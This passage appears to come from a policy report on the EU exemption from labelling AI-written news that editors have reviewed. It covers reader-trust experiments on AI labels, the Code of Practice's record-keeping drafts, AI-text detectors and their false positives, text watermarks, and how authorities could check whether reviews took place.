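Smaller studies have explored what people want a label to look like. Venkatraj, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Disclosure Needs for News Production and Journalism*, held focus groups with 21 Dutch citizens, who mostly favoured disclosure through source references and visual marks such as logos. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency is More Than a Label*, also held focus groups with 21 people, who wanted a statement such as "generated by AI" next to the author's name and marks in contrasting colours. Because the teams overlap and the number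 of participants is the same, the two papers probably describe the same focus groups and shouldn't be counted twice. A sample of 21 can show what kinds of label readers ask for, but not how many readers would ask for them.

Few people have much experience of such labels. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey had seen a notice in the past week saying that content was made with AI. In the 2025 survey, 6 percent of people in Britain saw one daily, compared with 33 percent in Japan.

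### Robot bylines before ChatGPT

In *Enter the Robot Journalist* (2014), the Swedish researcher Christer Clerwall tested readers' reactions to machine-written news when templates were still the only practical way to produce it. He gave each student one of two reports on an American football game, one by a Los Angeles Times journalist and the other by software, without naming the source. Ten of the 27 students who read the software's report thought a journalist had written it, and ten of the 18 who read the journalist's report thought software had. The only clear difference in the ratings was that students found the journalist's report more pleasant to read.

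*Automated Journalism*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken, combined 12 studies with a total of 4,473 participants. People found human-written and automated news equally credible, and rated the human articles slightly better in quality and much better in readability. But in the experiments that varied only what people were told about the author, telling them that a human wrote the article raised all three ratings.

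*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment in which journalists gave higher ratings to computer-written articles that carried a human byline, while ordinary readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written. So aversion to machine authorship wasn't universal, and it may be stronger among journalists than among the people they write for.

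The gap in readability has since closed, at least for short texts. Altay and Gilardi had ChatGPT 3.5, the 2023 version, write headlines for real news stories. When no headlines were labelled, people rated the AI's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals. Current models write far better, so the prose is unlikely to be what readers now hold against labelled AI text.

### How much a label costs

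In their first experiment, run in 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, half true and half false, half written by people and half by AI. Depending on the group, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" appeared on none of the headlines, all the AI ones, some of the AI ones, or some of both the AI and human ones. Half the participants rated how accurate each headline was, from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). The others rated how likely they would be to share it, also from 1 to 6.

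Labelling the AI headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on average, equivalent to one reader in six rating them one point lower and the rest not changing theirs. The margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.29 points, or from one reader in 25 to nearly one in three. Readers also gave human-written headlines lower ratings when the researchers falsely labelled them as AI-written, so the label itself caused the drop.

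For comparison, the researchers showed another group the false headlines with the label "false", which cut ratings by 9.33 percentage points, against 2.66 for the AI label. Readers evidently don't take "AI-generated" to mean "untrue", which is what some publishers fear. The AI label does lower ratings, but only slightly, and the broadcasters' letter makes the effect sound larger when it warns about undermining trust in the media.

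Other experiments mostly point the same way, though they don't all measure the same thing. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans whole articles that AI had actually produced, some with a label. Readers trusted the labelled articles less but rated them no less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, who are presumably the most likely to pay for news. Listing the AI's sources removed most of the loss of trust.

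A common weakness of this research is that its participants sign up to take surveys for money. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) avoided this by using a probability sample, meaning people selected at random from the whole adult population of the United Kingdom. Half read an article with an AI label and half read it without one. The label again lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The paper also lists earlier experiments that found no significant change in credibility or quality, so neither publishers nor campaigners can be sure whether a label will make readers think less of an article.

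The wording of a label matters too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider with 415 people. Readers found a message least credible when its label called it AI-"generated" and most credible when the label was AI-"influenced". The label didn't affect how credible they found the outlet, though they found a news agency more credible than a blog. The EU's icon comes with "generated" or "modified". "Modified" was a sensible choice over "manipulated", because people took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them, according to research summarised by *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

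### A label that mentions the editor

The experiment most relevant to the exemption would compare how much readers trust an AI-written article under three conditions: with no label, with the label "AI-written", and with the label "AI-written and checked by an editor". If readers trusted the article as much with the editor label as with no label, publishers would lose their best argument against labelling edited text. Two studies come close to this experiment.

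Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, tested why people give lower ratings to headlines labelled as AI-generated. Some participants got no explanation of the label. The researchers told others that AI had only improved the clarity and style, that it had written a first draft, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings among people who got no explanation and those told that AI had done everything. Among those told that AI had polished or drafted the text, the effect disappeared or was too small to detect.

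Unless told otherwise, readers assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. Altay and Gilardi call this expectation unrealistic. It would be fairly accurate under the EU exemption, because a newspaper's AI text needs a label only if nobody has properly reviewed it. If all AI text had to be labelled, readers would be wrong about every article that an editor had checked. This finding is probably the best experimental support for the exemption, and VAUNET and the other publishers' groups could have emphasised it more.

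Opponents of the exemption can also cite this experiment. If a short explanation removes the penalty, a newspaper can print it and safely tell readers how an article was written. But participants read the explanation as part of a study, just before the headlines, and someone scrolling through a news app is unlikely to read it at all.

The second study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* by Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), tested actual notices. People at a research campus read short articles that ChatGPT had adapted from the BBC, CNN and other outlets. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. Then one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other saw a paragraph that described what AI had done, stated that "Human editors reviewed the final version prior to publication", and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants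 rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, and could spend a token to see its source. After each set of four, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
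| Share of decisions in favour of subscribing | 50% | 44% | 28% |

A one-line notice did the outlet no measurable harm. The fuller notice, which told readers that people had reviewed the text, did worse on lifestyle articles and on subscriptions, though not on political articles. The reassurance seems to have backfired, which weakens the case for putting "AI-written, checked by our editors" above each story.

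But the study can't isolate the effect of the sentence about editors. The detailed notice was also longer, described the AI's work more vividly and invited complaints about errors, any of which might have put people off. The analysis covered only 34 participants, and the 28 percent is 10 yeses out of 36, so four more would have made it 39 percent. The overall difference from the first round fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant only for the articles that AI had largely written, where 4 of 18 choices were to subscribe. The unlabelled articles always came first, so boredom may explain part of the drop, although the one-line group read just as many articles.

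Participants' preferences didn't match their behaviour. When shown both versions, 22 of the 34 chose the detailed notice and 11 chose the single line. Twenty-four wanted governments to regulate disclosure in the news. Prajod (2026) concludes from this in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that the AI Act assumes human oversight resolves the concern, and that readers don't share that assumption. That fairly describes these 34 readers, most of them aged 25 to 34. But the interviewers asked about regulation in general, and someone who supports it may have no view on whether an editor's review should exempt a text from disclosure.

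Participants also proposed their own designs. Fifteen wanted a short notice with details available through an icon or a link, which is close to the layered disclosure that the Code encourages. Others suggested a bar showing the proportion of AI involvement, or a label for articles made without any AI.

One trade article about the Reuters Institute survey carries such a notice. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) is credited to "The Copilot" and edited by Abu-Fadel. According to a note at the foot, AI drafts these posts and editors then carefully edit them. Near the end, the article includes the statement that "The supplied source does not address" whether labels change how comfortable people feel. That reads like a language model commenting on the material in its prompt, and the edit missed it. A reader who saw the notice would at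 least understand where the sentence came from.

### Telling true from false

A label can lower trust without making readers better at judging what is true. Researchers measure that ability, called discernment, as the average rating people give true items minus the average they give false ones. If true headlines average 4.4 and false ones 3.1, discernment is 1.3. A label that lowers both averages by 0.2 would leave discernment unchanged.

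Altay and Gilardi found that people rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones when no headlines were labeled. An AI label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines.

A label may even do harm. Lin and Zhang had 433 people judge short science texts, both correct and incorrect, with and without a notice that AI had produced them. The notice made people believe the correct texts less and, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), the false ones more. In the example above, taking 0.2 from the true items and adding 0.2 to the false ones would cut discernment from 1.3 to 0.9. The reason false claims gain is unclear, but perhaps people associate machines with objectivity and so trust a dubious scientific claim more when it comes from one.

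Labels on pictures had similarly mixed effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But people also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They seem to have relied on the label instead of their own judgement.

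These results seem to weaken the case for labelling all AI text, because a label that doesn't track accuracy can't help readers judge it. Supporters can reply that the label is meant to show origin. The results are less relevant to the exemption than they appear, because the experiments put AI labels on true and false items alike. Under the exemption, labels go mainly on text that nobody checked, which is presumably wrong more often, so a reader who doubts labelled text would usually be right to do so. None of these experiments told people that the label meant nobody had checked the text, and testing that would be inexpensive.

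### Sharing, subscribing and changing one's mind

Publishers care most about what readers do, but there is less evidence on this, and the effects are often too small to detect. Altay and Gilardi found that labeling a headline made people say they were less likely to share it. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews research in which labels that only stated an AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with misleading posts, while labels about harm did more to discourage sharing. Another experiment in the same review found that a label made no significant difference to reported engagement.

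The closest evidence on subscriptions is the campus study, in which participants said yes in 14 of 32 decisions with a one-line notice and 17 of 34 without one. If that holds for real newspapers, a brief label such as the EU's two capital letters costs a publisher almost nothing. That would be good for newspapers, but it would undermine the argument that the exemption rewards checking, because in the earlier example checking paid only if the label cost the newspaper more than €15.

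A publisher's reasons for using AI may matter more to readers than the fact that it did. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which news organisations explained why they had used an AI-generated picture. People responded better when the reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money, or when there was only a disclaimer. Even the privacy explanation left the organisation less trusted than a photograph did. The same probably applies to text. "AI translated this so that our Polish readers could have it today" is a better and more informative notice than "AI-generated". Most of the public already suspects that publishers use AI to save money, since people in the 2025 Reuters Institute survey were far more likely to expect AI to make news cheaper than to make it more trustworthy.

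Labels also do little to stop people from being persuaded. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) describes a study in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, with a label that credited either AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference, even though most people believed it. The original paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), notes that people's ratings of political content are a poor guide to how much it persuades them. A reader could therefore think less of an editorial on the swimming pool because it was labeled "AI", and still be persuaded that the pool should close.

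If a label doesn't make a text less persuasive, it can't do much against manipulation by argument, which weakens the European Commission's justification for Article 50. The right-to-know argument still holds, because readers can have a right to a fact that won't change their minds.

### The article without a label

The exemption means that some AI-written articles carry no label, so what readers infer from a missing label matters at least as much as how they react to a visible one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on edited news, and several related findings suggest different answers.

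In fact-checking, when only some false stories carry a warning, people find the unlabelled stories more believable, including false ones that nobody has checked. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. If AI labels worked the same way, each label on an unchecked article would make readers slightly more confident that people wrote the unlabelled ones.

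In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 100 articles a day, 30 of them drafted by AI. Editors check 25 of those, so only the other five get a label. A reader who takes "no label" to mean "no AI" will be wrong about 25 of the 95 unlabelled articles, or 26 percent. If the paper had to label all AI text and did so, the reader would be wrong about none. If there were no labels at all, the reader might not have made that inference. If so, the exemption, even when applied honestly, misleads readers about authorship more than having no labels would.

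Many readers no longer assume that a person wrote what they read. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 34 percent thought the media always or often write the text of articles mostly with AI. In *News Bylines and Perceived AI Authorship* (2024), an experiment by Haiyan Jia, Alyssa Appelman and colleagues, 269 people read the same article with bylines that ranged from a staff writer to AI. The more they thought AI had contributed, the less credible they found the article, whatever the byline said. Some who saw only "staff writer" suspected AI because the byline named nobody. MassLive's editor, who runs AI articles under "MassLive Staff", may therefore be misleading fewer readers than his critics suppose.

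General suspicion also does harm. In a 2019 study, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and told them that AI had written some or all of them. People trusted the supposed AI profiles less when they believed they were looking at a mixture, but not when they thought AI had written every profile. The researchers called this the replicant effect. Amazon's bookshop is a similar mixture, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes how any title there can come under suspicion because buyers can't verify where a book came from.

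A newspaper that relies on the exemption also mixes AI-written and human-written articles without distinguishing them. If the replicant effect carries over to news, a reader who learns this may trust the reporters' own stories less. That risk gives publishers a selfish reason to label edited AI text, or at least to label the articles that people wrote, as one campus participant suggested.

Readers don't seem to mind AI's involvement, though, when nobody tells them about it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared posts written by people with posts altered by AI, all without labels, and found no penalty for the altered ones. The paper separates the effect of AI on a text from the effect of telling readers about it, which other studies combine, and in this case only telling readers could have done any damage. It also found that when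 the prompt let the AI add new material, the post could seem more credible although nobody had verified the addition. A newspaper would run the same risk if AI added a paragraph of background to the pool story.

Readers can't be expected to notice that AI wrote a text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which estimated that AI wrote some or all of 9 percent of new articles, cites several experiments in which people rarely recognised AI text without cues or experience. When the exemption removes the label, readers will therefore probably not react to the AI use unless they learn of it some other way.

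### Disclosing compared with being found out

People who voluntarily disclose using AI are trusted less than those who keep quiet about it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), which asked about professors, investment funds, job applicants and others. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the explanation is that disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate, and trust fell whether or not people already suspected AI. The penalty would therefore probably persist even if everybody assumed that newspapers use AI.

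In the last of their 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. This supports the argument that hiding AI use is a risk for publishers, but doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking. The earlier example assumed that the loss from exposure was 20 times the loss from a label. For a newspaper with a 2 percent chance of exposure, the ratio would have to exceed 50 before labelling was in its own interest. Nothing in these experiments suggests a ratio that large.

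They also concern people who used AI without saying so. A newspaper in the EU that reviewed its text could add that it had checked every fact and followed the law. It is not known whether readers would accept that excuse.

Trusting News has looked at the same evidence and still favours telling readers, as it argues in *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*. It concedes that some audiences see any association with AI as a warning sign, and that people who get a disclosure tend to want more information. Half of the 34 campus participants said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its AI use, because it seemed more transparent. Two of them worried that outlets might use disclosure to look honest while understating how much AI had done.

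### Real newspapers, over time

Nearly all of this research uses outlets that participants have never heard of, or no outlet at all. Altay and Gilardi's headlines had no source, and the campus study invented a news organisation. This prevents participants' existing opinions of an outlet from affecting the results, but it also leaves out reputation, which publishers argue about most. VAUNET's members and Europe's national dailies have spent decades building reputations, and a label that would badly damage trust in an unknown website might matter little to a reader who has trusted a paper for 20 years. Some of the campus participants said they cared less about what an outlet disclosed than about which outlet it was.

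Regular subscribers could also be the readers who feel most let down by a label, since in Toff and Simon's experiment the label did the most damage among people who trusted the news. An experiment with a fictional outlet can't show which reaction is stronger, because the outlet has no regular subscribers.

Readers also overlook labels. The campus researchers told participants to read the notice at the top of each article, but six of the 40 still missed or skipped it at least once, so the analysis covers only 34. Someone reading on a phone in a queue will miss far more. The penalties measured in laboratories are therefore probably larger than a newspaper would see on the first day. After a year of seeing labels daily, readers might ignore them completely, as the broadcasters predict, but no hour-long experiment can test that.

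The yearly surveys at least show that familiarity with AI hasn't softened people's view of AI news:

| Year | Use generative AI weekly | Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | Comfortable with news made entirely by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 14% | 58% |
| 2025 | 34% | 12% | 62% |
| 2026 | 51% | 12% | 67% |

The 2026 comfort figures appear to be averages for nine countries, and the other figures for six. Weekly use nearly tripled in two years, while the gap between the last two columns grew from 44 points to 55. If readers were going to get used to AI in the news, some sign of it should have appeared by now. They may still do so, since labels are new to most people.

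A newspaper could measure the effect of a label much better than a university can, by showing its AI notice to a random half of its subscribers for several months and comparing how many in each half cancel. If 2 percent normally cancel in that time, the standard formula gives about 13,800 people in each half for the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 2.5 percent. Large national papers have enough digital subscribers for this and most local ones don't, though a group that owns dozens of local titles could run the test across all of them. The same trial could include a third version of the page whose notice also mentions the editor's check, which is the comparison most relevant to the argument over the exemption.

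## Whether outsiders can check that the review took place

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an editor checked an article. Suppose the article on the swimming pool appears in a European newspaper without an AI label. The editor knows whether AI wrote it and whether anyone compared it with the minutes, and a few colleagues may too. Everyone else has to infer this from the newspaper's records, if it keeps any, or from the text.

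### What the Code's drafts asked publishers to record

A record of each review would be the clearest evidence that it took place. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025), by the independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, would have required publishers that relied on the exemption to keep "minimal documentation" showing that somebody had reviewed the text. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) kept that phrase but dropped half of the items required. The final Code, which the European Commission published in June, replaced the documentation with a general policy.

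| What a signatory must put on file | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it organises reviews, and with what staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The date of each review and approval | Yes | No | No |
| A reference to the approved version, such as a file name | Yes | No | No |
| Media companies may rely on existing procedures instead | No | Yes | Yes |

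The final Code dropped the date and file name, the only two items about a particular text. They would not have proved that a review was careful, because an editor who clicks "approve" after ten seconds produces the same date and file name as one who spends half an hour checking the text. But they could have exposed an implausible claim. Suppose a bank says that two economists review its AI-drafted commentary, and its records show 90 approvals in one day. If both worked eight hours without a break, they had less than 11 minutes per text. Under the final Code, an authority can read that the bank has two reviewers, but nobody has to tell it how many AI-drafted texts they approved.

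The December draft also required signatories to let anyone report unlabelled text confidentially, and to cooperate with media regulators, platforms and fact-checkers who wanted to assess their labelling. The later versions only encourage signatories to set up a confidential reporting channel. Signatories to the final Code must still investigate substantiated reports of missing labels.

The review policy is an internal document, and signatories have to publish only the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. Commenting on another part of the Code, which covers AI companies' marking systems, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for public summaries of compliance measures and test results, or access on request without having to give a reason. Doing the same for review policies would at least let readers see who is supposed to check the bank's commentary.

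### Who wanted fewer records

The clearest objection on record came from the Swedish and Norwegian Unions of Journalists. Besides arguing from editorial freedom, they claimed that the documentation would undermine journalism's exemptions under data protection law. They did not oppose labels as such. In September 2025 the Norwegian Union of Journalists (2025) had called labelling an effective tool against disinformation, and pointed out that media run by an editor already have duties under press ethics.

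The March draft moved in the direction the unions wanted, but that doesn't show that their letter caused the change. Bontcheva and colleagues credited comments from hundreds of participants, member states and members of the European Parliament. They also said they had made anything that went beyond the Act voluntary, and the Act contains nothing about keeping records. The broadcasters' joint letter can't have influenced the Code, because the EBU and its partners sent it a week after the final version appeared.

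Since March the Code has also stated that its rules on review must not affect the protection of journalistic sources. The unions' letter doesn't mention sources, but a record of the editor's changes could expose one. For example, a council official might leak a memo about the pool, and the model might draft the article from the reporter's notes. If the editor then protects the official by deleting the detail that the memo came from the finance department, the record would preserve that detail.

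People are also easier to identify from unpublished drafts than they used to be. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models single pieces of anonymous writing and asked who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 found the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. The model needs to have seen a lot of someone's writing, so it probably couldn't identify most council officials, but it might identify a source who writes a blog.

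The need to protect sources is a strong reason not to make newspapers hand over drafts or edit histories, but it hardly applies to a date and a link to the published article, which reveal nothing about a source. The objection about independence is harder to dismiss, because an authority that can demand a newspaper's files could do so every week out of spite.

Much of that danger would go away if a press council held the power instead of the state. It could draw 60 AI-drafted articles at random and ask for the record of each review. If 5 percent of all such articles had no record, the chance that all 60 would have one is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. Finding all 60 records would therefore be fairly good evidence that fewer than 5 percent were missing. But a press council could check only its member publications, and it would have to trust each newspaper to identify its AI-drafted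 articles.

### Counting AI articles from outside

Without records, outsiders can examine the text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It used Pangram, a detector made by Pangram Labs, where some of the researchers work. Pangram classed 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, 9.1 percent in all.

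The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure and found it in seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Under the EU's rule, an editor's review could have exempted the other 193 articles from disclosure, but readers could not have told from the articles whether it had.

The share of articles containing AI text was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal together, 4.6 percent of opinion pieces contained AI text, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles. Guest contributors were much more likely to use AI than staff columnists. The editors of guest pieces may not have known this, and an editor who believes that a senator wrote an op-ed has no reason to ask whether it needs a label.

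Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human. They found at least one invented or unfounded claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. This is the closest thing to outside evidence about editors' checks, and it suggests that many of the AI articles had either no check or a poor one. It can't show which, because CNET's editors missed errors in articles that CNET says they reviewed. The type of newspaper may also explain part of the difference, since small papers publish more AI text and have fewer editors. Both figures are probably too low, because an outside researcher can catch only mistakes that can be looked up.

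Desai and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2025 study, ran the latest version of Pangram on 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. It classed 812 of them as human-written, leaving 18.8 percent, about twice the 2025 share. But the researchers used these articles to compare detectors, so the figure isn't an estimate for newspapers as a whole.

Their more important result is that anyone can now do this kind of checking. On a large collection of texts, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of the fully AI-generated ones, as many as Pangram did, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Checking 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27.

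These results are for English, but the EU has 24 official languages. In the 2025 study, researchers used software to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, and Pangram gave the same result for the translation as for the original 83 percent of the time. When the results differed, it was usually because Pangram no longer detected AI in the translation. Fewer researchers have studied newspapers in other languages. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), which trained a detector on Turkish news, found no earlier measurement of AI use in Turkey's news media.

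### How false alarms distort the count

A detector's false positives are the human texts it wrongly flags as AI. Pangram's maker says its false positive rate on news is one in 100,000. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write one, and it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. The rate can be much higher for other detectors and other kinds of writing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged as many as 2.2 percent of manuscripts in some months before AI tools became popular.

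The effect depends on how much AI text there really is. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10,000 articles, and the detector catches 97 percent of the AI ones:

| AI articles among the 10,000 | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 0.1% | 97 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 (1%) | 2.2% | 97 | 218 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.1% | 1,940 | 8 | 19.5% |
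| 2,000 (20%) | 2.2% | 1,940 | 176 | 21.2% |

False positives barely affect the estimate for a newspaper that uses AI heavily, but for one that rarely uses it, a detector with a false positive rate of 2.2 percent would triple the estimate, and humans would have written more than two thirds of the articles it flagged. At that rate, false positives alone could account for the 1.7 percent that Pangram found at large American papers. With a rate of 0.1 percent, most of that figure reflects actual AI use.

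If the error rates are known, the standard Rogan-Gladen correction can estimate the true share. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the second row, (3.15 − 2.2) ÷ (97 − 2.2) gives 1.0 percent, which is the true figure. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers have applied this method to Pangram's labels on scientific papers. For the 2025 newspaper study, it changes 9.1 percent to 9.3 percent at the low error rate and 7.3 percent at the high one, so the main finding holds either way.

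The correction fixes the total but can't show which 218 of the 315 flagged articles in the second row were written by humans. To fine a newspaper over one flagged article, an authority would need to be sure that the detector's error rate was very low, and would still have to show that nobody had reviewed the text.

### Two identical articles

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text cannot show whether an editor reviewed an article, because a good review may leave the text unchanged. If a model's draft says the council voted nine to six and the editor confirms this in the minutes, the published article can be word for word what the model wrote.

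| What happened to the pool article | Label required? | What a detector finds | What a log of the editor's changes shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafted it, and the editor checked every fact and found no errors | No | AI | Approval, no changes |
| AI drafted it, and the editor corrected only the grammar | Yes | AI | Approval, several changes |
| AI drafted it, and the editor approved it unread | Yes | AI | Approval, no changes |
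| A reporter wrote it, and nobody checked it | No | Human | Approval, no changes |

The first and third rows look the same from outside, though only one is lawful. The log is misleading, since the editor who only fixed commas appears to have worked hardest. To prove that its reviews took place, a newspaper would have to record what the editor checked and against which source, for example "vote and costs checked against minutes, page 12", but no version of the Code has required this.

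Detectors may soon reveal more about how an article began. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who wrote the words and who supplied the ideas, meaning the claims and their organisation. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified who supplied the ideas 90 percent of the time. Such a tool might distinguish an article built on a reporter's notes from one that a model produced by itself, but it would not show whether anyone reviewed the draft before publication.

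### Machine-readable marks

Since 2 December, even older AI systems have had to put machine-readable marks in their output. The final Code accepts a watermark alone for plain text, because copying and pasting the words leaves behind the kind of signed note of origin that a picture or document file can carry.

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one well-known method, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from the favoured half. Someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half. In 400 words written by a person, about 200 will by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If the model's version of the pool article has 240, that is four standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance in about one text in 30,000.

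Editing weakens the watermark. If the editor rewrites half of a 400-word text, the 200 remaining words include about 120 favoured ones and the 200 new words about 100. The total of 220 is two standard deviations above the average for human text, a level that about one human text in 44 would reach. Short texts are as difficult to check. An 80-word summary with the same watermark would have 48 favoured words where chance would give 40, but about one human text in 27 would have at least as many. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in fact-checking systems, repeated rounds of editing degrade the marks until nobody can cleanly separate the human part from the AI part.

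The European Commission's final Code takes account of this weakness. It exempts very short text from watermarking, and it lets companies limit the detector for plain text to vetted users, including authorities, fact-checkers, researchers and the media, until the technology improves. An ordinary reader who suspects the pool article may therefore be unable to check it, although a rival newspaper could. The December draft also required companies to offer a signed certificate with any text, which would have let a publisher prove where a passage came from, but this became a recommendation in March.

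Reliable watermarks would help outsiders tell whether AI wrote an article, with fewer false alarms than guessing from style. They would not show whether an editor reviewed it, because a strong watermark means only that nobody changed much of the text. The editor may have found nothing wrong, or no editor may have looked.

### Editors in name only

The exemption assumes that the person answering for a text has some connection with it. But a website that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day can name an editor as easily as a newspaper can. In one extreme case, Russell and colleagues found that every article in a publication called Argonaut was credited to a reporter who was an AI persona. They could find no details about any of its staff. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* mentions a random sample of web pages in which nearly half of the English-language ones were primarily AI-generated,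 so such sites have plenty of material.

A site meets one condition of the exemption if a real person owns it and accepts legal responsibility. Whether it meets the other, human review, can sometimes be judged from the number of articles it publishes, as with Quartz's 50 stories a day. If a site with one editor publishes 300 articles of 400 words a day, the editor has 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, just long enough to read it once without opening a source. A regulator could make that calculation from the home page, and it would be good evidence that the review was superficial. The site could remove that evidence by listing five editors or by publishing only 30 articles a day.

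A site that doesn't name its editor isn't necessarily breaking the law. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the public should be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility, and the Code requires signatories to publish contact details. But the Media and Journalism Research Center, a non-profit that studies media ownership, thinks the law itself doesn't appear to require either. If that is right, a site that hasn't signed the Code could withhold its editor's identity until an authority asked for it.

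### The declaration to platforms

Very large platforms such as Facebook could also provide a check, because news organisations that want the extra protection in Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act must assure the platform that all their AI content is reviewed. A publisher that makes a false declaration could lose that protection, which might hurt it more than a modest fine.

The platform cannot verify the statement any better than anyone else can. If it has reasonable doubts about whether an outlet is subject to editorial oversight, the regulation directs it to seek confirmation from the national regulator or press council, but there is no such step for doubts about the outlet's use of AI. A platform could run a detector over everything the outlet posts, but it would learn only how much of the text AI had written, not whether anyone had reviewed it.

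The declaration also discourages labels. A newspaper that labels an article as AI-written seems to contradict its declaration to the platform, though it may have reviewed the article and added the label as a courtesy to readers. To avoid the question, a cautious publisher would leave the label off reviewed text, without telling its readers that AI wrote it.

### Supervisors and complaints

Member states choose the national authorities that enforce the rule. In Luxembourg, a bill gives the task to the media regulator, ALIA, according to its notice *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*. In Germany, the federal states wanted their own media authorities to supervise public-interest text. The federal government refers people to the Federal Network Agency for information about the new duties, but that doesn't settle who will supervise newspapers.

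ALIA's notice lists signs of genuine human oversight that can justify leaving off the label: an identifiable person who proofreads and approves the text, the ability to change or reject what AI proposes, and the "traceability" of these interventions. The final Code expressly doesn't require records of individual reviews, so the standard is still uncertain. A publisher in Luxembourg would be wise to keep such records anyway, because ALIA, its future supervisor, seems to expect them.

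Suppose a reader complains that the pool article was AI text that nobody had checked. Her evidence is that a detector flagged the text as AI-written and that the article misreported the vote. The newspaper replies that its editor checked the article and made a mistake. The authority can ask for documents and question the editor, but if the newspaper kept no record, the authority has only the editor's word. The error could have come from a careless review, an honest mistake or no review at all. The complaint would have a much better chance if the article contained a leftover instruction to the model, or if the site published articles too fast for anyone to check them.

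The best evidence of whether the review took place will usually come from staff, which a one-person website does not have. A sub-editor may have watched colleagues approve articles unread, which no detector can reveal, and EU law on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The dispute at Politico also depended on staff, who knew that nobody was editing the summaries.

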